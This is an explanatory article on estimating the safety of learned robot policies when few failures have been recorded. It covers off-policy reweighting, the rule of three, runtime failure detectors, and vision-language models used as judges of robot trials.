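The improvement was five more failures caught in a small test, with no extra false alarms. The project began with 35 real failures, and the improvement was on the same kinds the robot had already recorded, which were missed pickups, slips and drops. A hospital could use the same method to turn a few recorded tray spills into many varied examples, but it would need a recording of a fall down a staircase before it could generate others.

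## Can safety be checked with data that contain no failures?

Before a hospital lets a newly trained policy drive the tray robot, engineers have to estimate how often the robot will hurt people. They can calculate the risk from the old log, run supervised trials, or install software that warns of trouble during a trip. Without recorded failures, each of these methods can make a dangerous robot appear safe.

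### Estimating the risk from an old log

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform, using data that a different policy produced. The basic method gives each recorded trip a weight,

w = π(a|s) / π_b(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action and π_b(a|s) is the probability that the behaviour policy took it. The estimated collision rate is the average of w × c over all trips, where c is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

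Suppose the tray robot's only decision on each trip is whether to take a blind corner slowly or fast. The staff took it fast on 100 of 1,000 trips, and the new policy would do so half the time.

| Speed | Trips | Collisions | Weight | Weighted collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 900 | 9 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 5 |
| Fast | 100 | 5 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 25 |

The estimate is 30 in 1,000, or 3 percent. As expected, this is halfway between the recorded rates of 1 percent for slow trips and 5 percent for fast ones.

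Now suppose the staff always went slowly and had 10 collisions in 1,000 trips. Each trip has a weight of 0.5, so the estimate for the new policy is 0.5 percent. The true rate is 0.5 percent plus half the collision rate for fast trips, so it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 50.5 percent. Because the data contain no fast trips to reweight, the estimate leaves out any collisions on them. A common variant, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of trips, gives 1 percent. That is correct only if fast trips have the same collision rate as slow ones.

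The weights should average about 1, but they average 0.5 because the log lacks half of what the new policy would do. The engineers can therefore tell that the log doesn't fully cover the new policy, but not how dangerous the missing half is.

If the log contains no collisions, every c is 0 and the estimate is zero for any new policy, no matter how many fast trips the log contains. Estimates based on only a few fast trips are also unstable. If the staff had gone fast on only 10 of the 1,000 trips, each fast trip would have a weight of 50, and a single collision would move the estimate by 5 percentage points. When a trip involves several decisions, their weights multiply. With the weights in the table, a trip that took ten blind corners fast would have a weight of almost 10 million. Engineers can fill the gaps with a learned model's predictions, but the estimate will be too low if the model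 predicts too few collisions.

### The rule of three

Trials of the new policy avoid the coverage problem because they record its own actions. If the policy fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n,

which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 clean trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 1 percent, because a robot that failed more often would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 300. Lowering the bound to one in 5,000, the injury rate in the earlier example, takes 15,000 clean trips.

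The bound applies only to whoever was driving. If the staff made the 15,000 clean trips, it bounds the staff's failure rate and leaves the new policy's unknown. A trial that a nurse had to interrupt doesn't count as clean. The bound is also unreliable if engineers test many policies and keep one that passes. A policy with a 1 percent failure rate completes 300 trials without a failure about 5 percent of the time, so among 20 such policies there is a 63 percent chance that at least one passes.

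The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the robot will work. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that, on one set of simulated household tasks, its policies succeeded 79 percent of the time under normal conditions, 60 percent when the lighting changed, and 34 percent when the camera moved. More trials with the original camera would have made the 79 percent estimate more precise, but they would not have revealed the drop when the camera moved.

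Suppose the hospital ran its 300 clean trials by day, but 5 percent of future trips will be at night. With no night trials, the failure rate at night could be anything up to 100 percent. The bound for all trips is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6 percent. The night failure rate is unlikely to be that high, but the daytime trials can't rule it out.

### Detectors that learn from successes alone

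A detector can reduce the remaining risk by warning during a trip, so that the robot stops or calls for help. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns what successful runs look like and raises an alarm when a run differs too much from them.

FAIL-Detect scores how unusual each moment of a run is. The most reliable score came from a network trained to convert observations from successful demonstrations into standard random noise. When an observation is unfamiliar, the network's output tends to be larger than expected. The system then uses a separate set of successful runs to set an alarm threshold for each moment. The threshold is the average score at that moment plus a margin, chosen so that about 95 percent of successful runs stay below it throughout.

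This procedure, called *conformal prediction*, limits false alarms to 5 percent of successful runs if conditions stay the same. It doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector will catch. The 5 percent limit also requires setting the margin with at least 19 successful runs, because a new successful run has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring higher than all n runs used to set it. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues had hundreds for their main simulated tests. For the real robots, which folded towels and cleaned up spills, they set the margins with 12 to 23 runs, which was sometimes too few for the 5 percent limit.

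*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, and guessing would score 50 percent. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robots, using the best score in each test. Choosing the best score after the tests makes these figures somewhat flattering. If false alarms had stayed at exactly 5 percent, a balanced accuracy of 76 percent would mean the detector caught 57 percent of failures.

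If a policy fails on 1 percent of trips, such a detector would catch about 6 of the 10 failures in 1,000 trips and raise about 50 false alarms. Staff might soon start ignoring its warnings, since about eight in nine would be false.

Changed conditions make false alarms more common. When the real robots were given a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour, thresholds set under normal conditions sometimes flagged most runs, including successful ones. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but this requires collecting those runs first.

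*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector designed to avoid alarms about harmless novelty. FIPER warns only if the observations look unusual and the policy's proposed actions are also uncertain. It wouldn't react to a new poster in the corridor if the policy still clearly favoured one way of driving. It needs only successful runs, and across five simulated and real environments it predicted failures more accurately and earlier than existing methods. Its obvious weakness is that it would not warn about a policy that drives confidently into a glass door, because the proposed actions would not be uncertain.

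### Detectors that also learn from failures

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector trained on both successful and failed runs. A small network calculates a failure score from the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. The researchers labelled each run only as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong. For tests on a real robot arm, they collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and kept three of the tasks out of training.

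The detector scored a random failure higher than a random success 87 percent of the time on real tasks from the training set, but only 64 percent of the time on real tasks kept out of training. Guessing would give 50 percent. In simulation, the figures were 81 and 78 percent. On the real arm, then, failures from ten tasks helped the detector only a little in recognizing failures on the other three. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied than the simulated ones, so their failures had less in common.

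The detector learns from failures, but its alarm threshold is calibrated only on successful runs, as in FAIL-Detect. On new tasks, false alarms exceeded the chosen limit in three of the five test settings because the calibration on familiar tasks didn't transfer.

These results don't show how much the failures helped. The researchers also tested the scoring method from FAIL-Detect, but they adapted it to learn from failures too. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison by testing four methods that use no failures and measure how much the policy's proposed actions vary or disagree. The table gives balanced accuracy for three robot policies on simulated tasks left out of training.

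| Detector | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four methods without failures | 67% | 73% | 59% |
| SAFE | 78% | 80% | 64% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 83% | 89% | 71% |

The two detectors trained with failures did better than the other four every time, although they also differ from them in design. All six used looser false-alarm limits than FAIL-Detect, at 15 to 25 percent, so their figures aren't directly comparable with FAIL-Detect's.

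Hide-and-Seek's advantage over SAFE comes largely from how it uses the labels. SAFE labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, which has the same drawback as the whole-attempt notes in the FailPatch experiments. Hide-and-Seek instead trains the most suspicious moment of a failed run to score higher than the most suspicious moment of a successful one:

penalty = max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run),

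where m is the required gap. In a direct test, this approach beat uniform labels by about 19 percentage points. On a real arm, it reached 91 and 97 percent balanced accuracy on two sets of new tasks, compared with 80 and 88 percent for SAFE.

A detector can also help explain its alarms. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, which separates a policy's internal activity into features and names many of them, such as "bowl grasped". MIND learns from successful and failed runs how these features behave before a failure, and each alarm lists the named features that contributed most. If the gripper closes short of a bowl, the features can indicate whether the error was in locating the bowl or in timing the grip. For the policy π0.5, MIND's features ranked a failure above a success 99 percent of the time.

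### Can a vision-language model count the failures?

Someone also has to decide which trials failed, and watching thousands of recordings takes a long time. Many projects now give this job to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images or video. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour in *No Free Checker* and found that verdicts that need fewer resources and come earlier tend to reveal less about the task.

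*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measured how reliable these models are. Its dataset contains 2,197 attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources, including the test runs that Selvaraj and colleagues released. Slightly more than half the attempts failed, and three-quarters of the failures happened naturally. Each of 13 models received the instruction and the recording for each attempt and had to classify it as a success or a failure.

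The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77 percent. The panel did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Models did well when success depended on which object had moved, and poorly when it depended on physical contact. On assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of its hole, no model exceeded 60 percent.

All five models specially trained to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they started from, though two of the differences were tiny. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 81 percent on a test in which 80 percent of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample of similar attempts, it labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. The published accuracy hid this problem because the test had few successes. A model that always answers "success" would likewise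 score well on a test with few failures.

In an informal review of a small share of the errors, Navasardyan and colleagues also read the written reasoning of the best open model, Gemma-4-31B. The model tended to treat unclear cases as successes. In one recording, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. Cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini's balanced accuracy from 77.3 to 79.7 percent. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

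A judge that misses failures also weakens the bound from the rule of three. If it detects only 70 percent of failures, 300 trials with none detected give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1% / 0.7, or about 1.4 percent. The engineers can make this correction only if they know the judge's detection rate, and measuring that rate requires recordings of failures.

### What a few failures make possible

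Detectors have the same limitation. Successful runs are enough to estimate how often a detector raises false alarms, but estimating how often it misses failures requires failed runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a guarantee of detection would require calibration on both kinds of run.

| Check | What it can establish without failures | What requires failures |
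|---|---|---|
| Reweighting an old log | Which of the new policy's actions the log lacks | A useful estimate of the failure rate |
| Trials of the new policy | An upper bound under the tested conditions | Learning how the policy fails |
| Detector | The false-alarm rate in familiar conditions | The share of failures it misses |
| Vision-language model as judge | How often it rejects a success | How often it accepts a failure |

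The rule of three roughly estimates how many failures a detector test needs. If a detector catches all of 10 recorded failures, the exact formula shows that it may still miss up to 26 percent of such failures. If it catches all of 30, the bound falls to about 10 percent. These bounds apply only if the engineers kept the failures out of training and the failures resemble the ones that matter. A test on thirty dropped trays doesn't measure whether the detector would catch a robot heading for the stairs. To test that, the engineers could run the detector on recordings of robots that staff stopped at the top of the stairs, as they would with a safety critic.
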